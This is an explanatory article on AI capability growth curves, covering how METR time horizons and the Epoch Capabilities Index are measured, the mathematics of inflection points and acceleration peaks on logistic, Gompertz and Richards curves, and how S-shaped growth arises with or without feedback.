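# Inflection points in AI capability growth: when progress speeds up, and when acceleration peaks before a ceiling

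## Capability curves and how AI capability is measured

A capability curve plots some measure of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do against time. The best-known curves have climbed steeply since about 2019. The practical question is whether a curve will continue straight, bend upward or flatten, and how to tell in advance from the data so far. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress will soon level off near human ability or continue toward systems more capable than large organisations of people. They think the evidence leaves both possibilities open.

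The inputs to AI are easier to measure than its capabilities. Over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 1.5 times a year, spending on it grew about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these multiply what they call effective compute by a little over ten each year. Capability still has to be measured directly, because the same growth in effective compute can produce different capability curves. If each further step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the step before, a tenfold yearly rise produces one step a year, and capability grows linearly. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also increases tenfold every year.

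### Level, speed, acceleration and growth rate

Let A be the level of capability on some measure. Its speed, A′, is how much A rises per unit of time. Its acceleration, A″, is how much the speed changes per unit of time. The growth rate, A′/A, is the speed divided by the current level, so a rise of 10 points in a year is 100% growth for a system that started at 10 and 2% for one that started at 500.

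The table below gives invented levels for four systems that all start at 10. The percentage beside each level is the yearly growth rate, which is the rise over the past year divided by the level a year earlier.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 (+100%) | 20 (+100%) | 12 (+20%) | 25 (+150%) |
| 2 | 30 (+50%) | 40 (+100%) | 15 (+25%) | 50 (+100%) |
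| 3 | 40 (+33%) | 80 (+100%) | 20 (+33%) | 75 (+50%) |
| 4 | 50 (+25%) | 160 (+100%) | 30 (+50%) | 90 (+20%) |
| 5 | 60 (+20%) | 320 (+100%) | 60 (+100%) | 96 (+7%) |
| On an ordinary axis | straight | bends up | bends up | bends up, then down |
| On a logarithmic axis | flattens | straight | bends up | flattens throughout |

Subtracting each level from the next gives the speed. In the linear column the speed is 10 every year and the acceleration is zero, while the growth rate sinks, because the same 10 points are a shrinking share of the total. The exponential column gains 10, then 20, then 40, so its speed and its acceleration both keep rising, but the growth rate stays put. (Instant by instant, that growth rate is about 69% a year, the natural logarithm of 2; compounding over twelve months turns it into a doubling.)

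In super-exponential growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. The levels in that column come from the formula 60/(6 − t), where t is the year. The formula has no value at year 6 because it would require dividing by zero. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular, and the curve in the table is a hyperbola. Super-exponential growth need not be singular. If the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, the level becomes enormous but stays finite at every date.

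The S-shaped column approaches a ceiling, K, of 100. It gains 15 points in the first year, 25 in each of the next two, 15 in the fourth, and about 6 in the fifth. Its acceleration changes from positive to negative at the inflection point, which falls at year 2.

Capability levels alone are a poor guide to what comes next. After two years, the S-shaped system has the highest level, at 50, and the super-exponential system has the lowest, at 15. At year 5, the linear and super-exponential systems are both at 60, but over the previous year the linear system gained 10 points and the super-exponential system gained 30.

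The last two rows of the table describe how each column looks on a chart. On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the steepness of the line is the speed. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 160 to 320, and the steepness of the line is the growth rate. This is why exponential growth is straight on a logarithmic axis, and why the S-shaped column flattens on it from the start, even while its speed is still rising. People who disagree about whether a curve is "accelerating" are sometimes looking at the same numbers on different axes.

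### The feedback loop

The usual reason for expecting super-exponential growth from AI is a feedback loop, classically described by the mathematician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

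Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes every human, but recursive self-improvement can begin well before that. In the broad sense, the term means AI systems contributing, in part or in full, to the development of better AI systems. It covers both a machine that redesigns its successor unaided and a team of engineers who write their training code with an AI assistant. The word "self" is used loosely, since what improves is usually the next model rather than the one doing the work. Genewein and colleagues also use the term broadly, and one of their examples is AI that curates or creates training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly already happening.

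They say that AI that speeds up research allows faster, more capable and more numerous AI systems to be run, which may speed up research further. The growth rate would then rise with the level, as in the super-exponential column. They also note that it is a strong assumption that this would continue, because frictions in finite systems normally slow growth long before the date at which the formula reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown at what point those frictions set in for the automation of AI research.

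### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Comparing any of these shapes with real AI systems requires a measure that works across many years of progress. Researchers mostly test AI on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems scored from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. In its data, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Each benchmark therefore covers only a small part of the growth in capability. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts,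 points out that scores on an old test and its harder replacement are not comparable, so they cannot be joined into a long-term trend line.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) grades tasks by how long they take people. The researchers, mainly from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put together 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

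Skilled professionals with an average of about five years of experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, and used their own estimates for 21 tasks without human times. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

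The next step is to fit a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, called the system's 50% time horizon. β determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.

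On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, has a time horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. Nearly all the early models would appear close to zero on a linear axis, so researchers usually plot the time horizon on a logarithmic axis, where a constant doubling time is a straight line.

The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that β, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a system would still complete about 12% of tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon.

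A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the AI can work unattended. The AI succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are based on a human who is new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

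These objections apply more to the level of the curve than to its slope. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a set of tasks that happened to be easy for AI would lengthen every model's horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model, which helps anyone studying the curve's shape. The measure also held up reasonably well when METR (2026) enlarged the task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

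METR's time-horizon estimates are less reliable at the top end. A fitted curve needs tasks on both sides of its midpoint, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, taken from METR's data file, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. As of October 2026, METR had logged no update to its time-horizon page since May.

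### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who took different exams. It works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. In Epoch AI's mathematics data, LLaMA-7B has a score only on the grade-school problems, and GPT-5 has no score on them. But Gemini 1.5 Flash has scores on both the grade-school problems (82%) and the competition problems (4%), and models like it show how much harder the competition problems are. With enough such overlaps, a single fit can place LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on the same scale.

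Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which closely resembles the one behind the time horizon:

expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The main difference from METR's method is that Epoch AI estimates D, along with C and α, from AI scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long the work takes humans.

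The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower the range of capability over which it separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The fit uses no release dates or computing power data, so it does not assume any trend over time. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score close to either end gives little information about the model's capability. Since Epoch AI revised the method in November 2026, the fit has been Bayesian, which yields a range of plausible values for each model. The published score is the average of that range. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126 (90% interval 121 to 130) and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162 (159 to 166).

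The index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including that some developers tune their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI also fits all the data jointly, so new results can slightly change the scores of old models and thus the earlier part of the curve.

The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other scores, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing by itself, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The ECI therefore has a speed and an acceleration but no meaningful growth rate, because adding 100 points to every model's score would change every value of A′/A without changing anything of substance. The time horizon has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that it has doubled. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about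 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that held, the same progress appeared as a straight line in the ECI and as exponential growth in the time horizon.

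## The inflection point, the peak of acceleration and the peak of the growth rate

On an S-shaped curve, speed is highest at the inflection point. Acceleration peaks earlier, at a much lower level, and has fallen to zero by the inflection point, though people often assume it is highest there. The S-shaped system in the table of invented levels had its inflection point at year 2, at a level of 50. Its acceleration peaked at about year 0.8, at a level of 21, and its growth rate was highest at the very start. Similarly, when a car pulls away from a traffic light, the driver feels the strongest push into the seat early on, and the push has faded to nothing by the time the car reaches its top speed.

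In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve crosses its tangent line, according to the textbook *Elementary Real Analysis* (2025). A curve lies above its tangent lines where it bends upward and below them where it bends downward, so a smooth curve has an inflection point where its acceleration changes sign. Zero acceleration alone is not enough. For example, the curve y = t⁴ has zero acceleration at t = 0, but it bends upward on both sides and never crosses its tangent there.

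### The three peaks on a logistic curve

The best-known S-curve is the logistic, which Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century to describe populations that approach a maximum size. Its equation is

A′ = kA(1 − A/K)

The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential at rate k, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

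The right-hand side is a parabola in the level A. It equals zero at A = 0 and A = K, so it is highest midway between them. Speed therefore peaks at A = K/2, where it equals kK/4.

Acceleration is the change in speed per unit of time. That equals the change in speed per unit of level, k(1 − 2A/K), multiplied by the speed itself:

A″ = k²A(1 − A/K)(1 − 2A/K)

The last bracket is positive below half the ceiling, zero at half the ceiling and negative above it. Acceleration therefore changes sign where speed is highest. This is true of any smooth curve, because speed rises while acceleration is positive and falls while it is negative.

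For the peak of acceleration, write x for A/K, the level as a fraction of the ceiling. Multiplying out the brackets gives

A″ = k²K(x − 3x² + 2x³)

The expression in the bracket has a peak or a trough where its slope is zero, which happens when 1 − 6x + 6x² = 0. The solutions are x = (3 − √3)/6, about 21.1%, and x = (3 + √3)/6, about 78.9%. Acceleration is greatest at the lower level and deceleration is greatest at the upper one. *A Study Over Determination of Asymptotic Deceleration and Absolute Acceleration Points* (Korkmaz, Oda and Başustaoğlu, 2018) derives the same two levels by differentiating with respect to time.

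The solution of the logistic equation gives the time between the peaks. If t₀ is the date of the inflection point, then

A = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), which rearranges to A/(K − A) = e^(k(t − t₀))

At the acceleration peak, the ratio on the left is (3 − √3)/(3 + √3) = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Taking logarithms shows that acceleration peaks ln(2 + √3)/k before the inflection point, which is about 1.317/k, or 1.9 early doubling times.

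Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, A′/A = k(1 − A/K). Tsoularis (2001) points out in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models* that this rate declines linearly as the level rises. It is close to k at the beginning, 79% of k at the acceleration peak and half of k at the inflection point. Because the growth rate only falls, a logistic curve never bends upward on a logarithmic axis.

### A worked example

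Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the early doubling time is one year, so k is 0.693. The system starts at 3.0, which puts the inflection point at year 5. Speed is measured in points per year and acceleration in points per year per year. The growth rate is instantaneous.

| Year | Level | Speed | Acceleration | Growth rate | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 67% | |
| 1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 65% | |
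| 2 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 62% | |
| 3.1 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 55% | acceleration peaks |
| 4 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 46% | |
| 5 | 50.0 | 17.3 | 0 | 35% | speed peaks |
| 6 | 66.7 | 15.4 | −3.6 | 23% | |
| 6.9 | 78.9 | 11.6 | −4.6 | 15% | slows hardest |
| 8 | 88.9 | 6.8 | −3.7 | 8% | |
| 10 | 97.0 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 2% | |

Between years 3.1 and 5, the system is still speeding up, but by less and less. The level more than doubles in that time, so someone watching only the level has no reason to suspect that the strongest acceleration is already over. The growth rate starts to fall sooner, but it drops only from 67% to 62% in the first two years, a change that small measurement errors could easily hide.

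Korkmaz and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the heights of eucalyptus trees over their first nine years and got a ceiling of 21.89 metres. On the fitted curve, acceleration peaks after about 1.4 years, at 4.6 metres, and the inflection point comes at about 3 years, at 10.9 metres. The trees followed the curve only roughly. Their largest yearly gain, 4.22 metres, came in the second year, and at nine years they were 23.40 metres tall, already above the fitted ceiling.

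### Gompertz and Richards curves

Half the ceiling is a special feature of the logistic, whose speed rises and falls symmetrically. The Gompertz curve, which began as an actuary's model of mortality in 1825, slows down earlier and approaches its ceiling more gradually:

A′ = sA ln(K/A)

Here the growth rate is s times the logarithm of K/A. Write L for that logarithm. It starts high and shrinks to zero as the level approaches the ceiling. Differentiating gives

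A″ = s²A · L(L − 1)
A‴ = s³A · L(L² − 3L + 1)

Acceleration is zero at the inflection point, where L = 1 and the level is K/e, or 36.8% of the ceiling. Acceleration peaks where the second line is zero and L is the larger root, (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. Rządkowski (2023) calculates in *Normalized Gompertz wavelets and their application* that this is at only 7.3% of the ceiling. The inflection point comes about 0.96/s later. A Gompertz curve has no fixed early doubling time to compare this gap with, because its growth rate increases without limit as one goes back in time.

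Richards's generalised curve adds an exponent, β, to the logistic:

A′ = kA(1 − (A/K)^β)

The exponent β controls how close to the ceiling K the level gets before the growth rate falls substantially. At half the ceiling, the bracket halves the growth rate in the logistic, where β = 1, but cuts it by only a sixteenth when β = 4. Tsoularis gives the level at the inflection point as K · (1/(1 + β))^(1/β), which tends to K/e, the Gompertz value, as β approaches zero and rises towards K as β increases.

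*Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (Jin, 2026) uses an equivalent curve to describe how plants green up in satellite images, and tabulates the level at which the curve is steepest. The table below combines some of these values with the acceleration peaks, which come from setting A‴ to zero. The last column gives the ceiling as a multiple of the level at the acceleration peak.

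| Curve | Level at acceleration peak | Level at inflection point | Ceiling ÷ level at acceleration peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 7.3% of K | 36.8% of K | 13.7 |
| Richards, β = 0.25 | 11.3% | 41.0% | 8.9 |
| Logistic (β = 1) | 21.1% | 50% | 4.7 |
| Richards, β = 2 | 30.7% | 57.7% | 3.3 |
| Richards, β = 4 | 43.3% | 66.9% | 2.3 |

Even if we knew for certain that acceleration had just peaked, we therefore would not know how much growth was left. From that point, the level would rise almost fourteenfold on a Gompertz curve but only a little more than double on a Richards curve with β = 4.

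*A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska, 2014) tries to forecast ceilings from the peak of acceleration, assuming logistic growth. In Germany, mobile phone subscriptions accelerated most in 1999, when there were 0.28 per inhabitant. Dividing by 0.211, the fraction of the ceiling at which a logistic's acceleration peaks, gives a ceiling of 1.33. The actual figure for 2013 was 1.30. The match is close, but luck probably played a part, because a logistic with that ceiling rises fastest at about 0.66 subscriptions per inhabitant, whereas Germany's largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.58 in the first year after the peak of acceleration. The next year's gain was only 0.09. On a Gompertz curve, the same 1999 figure would have implied a ceiling of 3.8. For Slovakia, the peak of acceleration was too blurred to date exactly, and estimates of the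 ceiling ranged from 0.57 to 1.09.

### Why a curve that levels off must have an inflection point

Any rising curve that bends upward for a while and later levels off below a ceiling has an inflection point, as long as its acceleration changes without jumps. The curve's equation determines only where that point is. The proof that it exists has five steps.

1. Choose a date b in the stretch where the curve bends upward. At b, acceleration is positive and the speed is some amount v above zero.
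2. Suppose that acceleration never became negative after b. The speed would then never drop below v, and the level would rise by at least v every year, for ever. In the worked example, the speed at year 3 is 11.1 points a year and the ceiling is 80 points away, so the level would break through it within about seven years. A curve that stays below its ceiling cannot do this.
3. Acceleration must therefore be negative at some later date, c.
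4. Since acceleration is positive at b, negative at c and never jumps, it passes through zero somewhere between them. The place where it changes sign is an inflection point.
5. Up to the first such point after b, acceleration is positive or zero, and at the point itself it is zero. Its highest value on that stretch must come earlier.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is also the core of ProofWiki's *Differentiable Bounded Convex Real Function is Constant*. A rising curve that always bends upward stays above its tangent line, which eventually passes any bound.

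The proof does not establish how long before the inflection point acceleration peaks. Acceleration can be strongest at the very start of the curve. The proof also does not limit the number of inflection points. Two successive S-curves with a plateau between them have three inflection points, one in each rise and one on the plateau, where progress stops slowing down and starts speeding up again.

A similar argument places the peak of the growth rate. Call the growth rate g, so that A′ = gA. Differentiating both sides gives

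A″ = (g′ + g²)A

where g′ is the change in the growth rate per unit of time. At an inflection point the left side is zero, so g′ = −g², and the growth rate is already falling. If the growth rate rises to a single peak, that peak too must come before the inflection point. On the logistic and Gompertz curves it has no such peak and falls throughout. With stronger feedback than the logistic's it can rise for a time, and its peak may then come before or after the peak of acceleration.

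### Curves that break the conditions

*Analytical growth equations and their Genstat 5 equivalents* (Heinen, 1999) compares growth equations for crops. Two of the equations have a maximum but no inflection point.

One of them is exponential growth that stops abruptly when the plant runs out of something it needs. In Heinen's example, a plant of 1 gram grows at a rate of 0.2 a day until it reaches 100 grams, which takes 23 days. Just before it stops, it gains 20 grams a day and its acceleration is at its highest, 4 grams per day per day. An instant later both are zero. The curve has a corner there, so it has no tangent to cross, and acceleration goes from positive to zero without becoming negative. This does not contradict the proof, which assumed that acceleration has no jumps. If the plant took even an hour to stop growing, its speed would fall smoothly from 20 to zero, and there would be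 an inflection point within or just before that hour, which would give almost no notice that growth was about to end.

On some curves with an inflection point, acceleration and speed peak at the same time. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct one that grows exponentially up to half its ceiling and slows down only from there. With a ceiling of 100 and a doubling time of one year, acceleration climbs to 24 points per year per year and drops to zero when the level reaches 50, which is also when speed peaks. The 1.9 doubling times between the peaks of a logistic curve therefore result from its gradual braking, and a ceiling alone does not guarantee them.

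Heinen's other equation without an inflection point is the Mitscherlich curve, A′ = k(K − A), in which speed is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. With the same starting weight, ceiling and k as before, the plant gains 19.8 grams a day at first and less every day after that. The curve is smooth and has a ceiling, but its acceleration is always negative, so it never changes sign.

Acceleration can also peak when there is no ceiling. The curve A = ln(1 + e^t) starts out almost exponential and gradually turns into a straight line. Its acceleration peaks at t = 0 and then falls towards zero without ever becoming negative, so the level keeps rising forever, eventually at a nearly constant speed. A peak in acceleration is therefore not in itself evidence of a ceiling, because growth may only be settling to a steady pace.

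### "Inflection point" in ordinary use

In journalism and business, an "inflection point" usually means a moment when growth takes off, and writers who announce one in AI generally mean that fast progress is about to begin. In mathematics, the inflection point of an S-curve is where growth is fastest. If AI capability followed such a curve and had reached that point, progress would slow down from then on.

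The loose use of "inflection point" is correct when progress has been slowing down and starts to speed up again, because acceleration then changes from negative to positive, as it does on the plateau between two S-curves. More often, writers mean an increase in the growth rate. If a measure that has doubled every year suddenly begins to double every six months, its speed doubles and its acceleration quadruples at that moment. Acceleration is positive both before and after the change, so there is no inflection point. On a logarithmic axis the change appears as a kink between two straight lines, and "trend break" is a better name for it.

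On a logistic curve, the nearest thing to a take-off is the point where acceleration is increasing fastest, at about 9.2% of the ceiling. Korkmaz and colleagues treat it as the start of actual growth, and Jin describes its use in dating the start of the growing season from satellite images. In the worked example, it falls at about year 1.7. Nothing changes in the system then. The growth rate is about 63% a year, slightly lower than before. The curve looks flat earlier only because the levels are small compared with the ceiling.

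The visible elbow of a curve is even less reliable, because it depends on how the chart is drawn. Jin shows that when the start of growth is defined by the geometric bend of the line, rescaling the axes can move it from 9.2% of the ceiling to 2.9%. The peak of acceleration stays at 21.1% however the axes are scaled. A pure exponential has no special point, although every chart of one seems to show an elbow. For a quantity that doubles every year, redrawing the vertical axis to reach 1,000 instead of 100 moves the elbow 3.3 years later.

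## How a growth curve becomes S-shaped, with and without feedback

An S-shaped growth curve can arise with or without feedback, which here means that the level already reached affects the speed of further growth. Both kinds of process can follow exactly the same equation, so the shape alone doesn't show that feedback drove the growth until it reached a limit, though people often read it that way.

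### Growth that uses up its room

In Verhulst's model of a population, each animal adds k animals a year, births minus deaths, as long as food and space are plentiful. Every additional animal lowers that figure for all of them by the same amount, until at K animals births only just replace deaths. Each animal's contribution is therefore k(1 − A/K), and multiplying it by the number of animals gives the logistic equation:

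A′ = kA × (1 − A/K)

Suppose k is 0.5 and there is room for 1,000 animals. A herd of 100 then grows by 45 a year, or 0.45 per animal. At 500 animals, crowding has cut growth to 0.25 per animal, but the herd is five times as large, so it grows by 125 a year. At 900, each animal adds only 0.05, so growth falls back to 45 a year.

The S shape requires both breeding and crowding. Without crowding, the herd would grow exponentially forever. If the animals didn't breed but wandered in from outside, and fewer settled as the land filled up, the herd would grow at speed c(1 − A/K) for some constant c. The result is the Mitscherlich curve, which has no inflection point. In Verhulst's model, the upward bend comes entirely from the feedback from breeding.

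The simplest model of an epidemic works the same way. For example, one person in a town of 1,000 might have an infection from which nobody recovers. Each infected person would pass it on to 0.5 others a day if everyone they met were healthy. When a share i of the town is infected, only a share 1 − i of the people they meet are healthy, so i′ = 0.5 · i(1 − i). New infections climb from one every two days to 125 a day around day 14, when half the town is infected. After that they fall, because infected people mostly meet each other. If people recover and become immune, the total number of cases still follows an S, but it levels off before everyone has caught the infection.

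### Imitation and outside influence

New products also spread from person to person, but advertising reaches people who know no previous buyer. Frank Bass combined the two in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). His model describes F, the share of eventual buyers who have already bought:

F′ = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last bracket is the share who have not bought yet. They buy at a rate of p + qF, where p is the constant effect of outside influence and qF is the effect of imitation, which grows as F rises. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and 16 million eventual buyers. If those rates are per year, sales start at 1.6 million units a year, all due to outside influence.

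Multiplying out the brackets gives

F′ = p + (q − p)F − qF²

This is a parabola in F that peaks at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). For the control unit, the peak is at F = 37.8%, so sales reach their maximum of about 2.5 million a year once 6 million people have bought. *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* describes the peak as the moment when market saturation starts to outweigh word of mouth.

The formula gives a share above zero only if q is greater than p. Otherwise sales are highest at launch and then decline, which Lilien and colleagues illustrate with blockbuster films. If q = 0, the solution is F = 1 − e^(−pt), and growth slows from the start. If p = 0, the model becomes the logistic and the inflection point is at 50%, but growth can start only if somebody already owns the product, because otherwise there is nobody to imitate.

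Outside influence has an even larger effect on the peak of acceleration. Adding p/q to F gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 + p/q and an early growth rate of p + q. A Bass curve is therefore a logistic with its lower end cut off at launch, and the larger p is relative to q, the more of that end is missing. Since acceleration on a logistic peaks at 21.1% of the ceiling, the Bass curve includes that peak only if q is more than 3.73 times p.

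| p | q | Acceleration peaks at | Inflection point at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 21.1% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 14.9% (year 3.0) | 46.1% (year 6.2) |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.9% (year 0.2) | 37.8% (year 2.8) |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | launch | 16.7% (year 0.8) |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | never positive | none |
| 0.40 | 0 | never positive | none |

The second row uses values typical of consumer products. In the fourth row, sales rise for most of a year, but they rise fastest on the first day, so an observer would see acceleration fade without ever seeing it build up.

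### Steady ability and a spread of difficulties

So far, breeding, infection or imitation has caused every upward bend. Differences in how readily people adopt are not enough to cause one. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) shows that if each person adopts at their own constant rate and nobody influences anybody else, adoption slows from the start, whatever the mix of rates. This is because the pool of people who have not adopted shrinks, and those left in it are increasingly the slow ones.

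The result changes if something outside the group is changing. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the example of a product whose price falls by the same amount every year. Each customer buys when the price drops to the most they are willing to pay. If those amounts follow a bell curve, few people buy at first, then many each year as the price passes through the middle of the range, and finally few again. The total number of buyers follows an S-curve even though no customer influences another.

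Benchmark scores can form an S-curve in the same way. Suppose an AI system's ability rises by one level a year, and the system answers a question correctly once its ability reaches the question's level. The test has 100 questions, most of medium difficulty. The last column shows the score on a harder test, in which every question is four levels higher.

| Year and ability level | Questions at this level | Score | Score on the harder test |
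|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 37 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 63 | 1 |
| 6 | 21 | 84 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 95 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 99 | 37 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 63 |

The gain in each year is the number of questions at that level. The gains increase most between years 3 and 4, from 11 to 21 points, and are largest in year 5, as the score passes 50. Ability has neither accelerated nor slowed down. In general,

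speed of the score = speed of ability × density of questions at the current ability

so with steady progress, the inflection point is wherever the questions are most densely packed. A test with equally many questions at every level would give a straight line that stops abruptly at 100.

Real systems do not switch from failure to success at an exact level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the smooth formula that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, σ(α(C − D)), in which the slope α is steeper the less a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If capability C rises by s units a year, the score S satisfies

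S′ = αs · S(1 − S)

This is Verhulst's equation, with αs in place of k and a ceiling of 100%. In a herd, the speed is proportional to A because animals breed, but a higher benchmark score does not itself cause faster growth. The factor S appears in the equation only because a low score means that the system's ability is still at the lower end of the range of difficulties, where there are few tasks.

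Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the capability of the leading models had risen roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. How long the S-curve lasts depends on the benchmark's slope as well as on the speed of AI progress. At 0.55 units a year, scores take eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and two years on one with a slope of 4.

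*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the score a language model can attain after further training closely follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of the computation used for its initial training. If that computation grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the attainable score also follows an S-shaped curve over time.

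Published benchmark scores do look S-shaped. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best scores achieved so far on several benchmarks. A logistic curve fits best for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a ceiling of 92%. For HumanEval, a programming test, a Gompertz curve fits best, but its ceiling is 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%. Even the plausible ceilings may be weak evidence about AI's limits because, as Ho and colleagues point out, errors in a benchmark's questions limit the highest achievable score.

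The spread of difficulties need not be symmetrical. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), difficulties in structured tests are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of questions that few experts can answer. If the logarithm of difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, only 16% of the questions fall below the most common difficulty. Steadily rising ability would then produce an inflection point at a score of 16%, followed by a long slowdown.

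### Inputs that surge and level off

Capability can also follow an S-curve because one of its inputs does. If capability is proportional to the computing power in use, and investment in computing power surges and then levels off, capability does the same. If each year's spending instead adds to what earlier years achieved, capability keeps rising in a straight line after spending levels off, and its growth slows only if spending falls.

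A well-known study of doctors shows how easily such an input can be mistaken for feedback. In the mid-1950s, sociologists tracked when 125 doctors in four Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their study, published as *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of people adopting something because their colleagues had. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data, adding the number of advertising pages for the drug in three medical journals. They reduced each advertisement's weight by a quarter every month. Weighted this way, advertising by Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, rose for about seven months and then flattened. The share of doctors who had adopted the drug closely tracked it.

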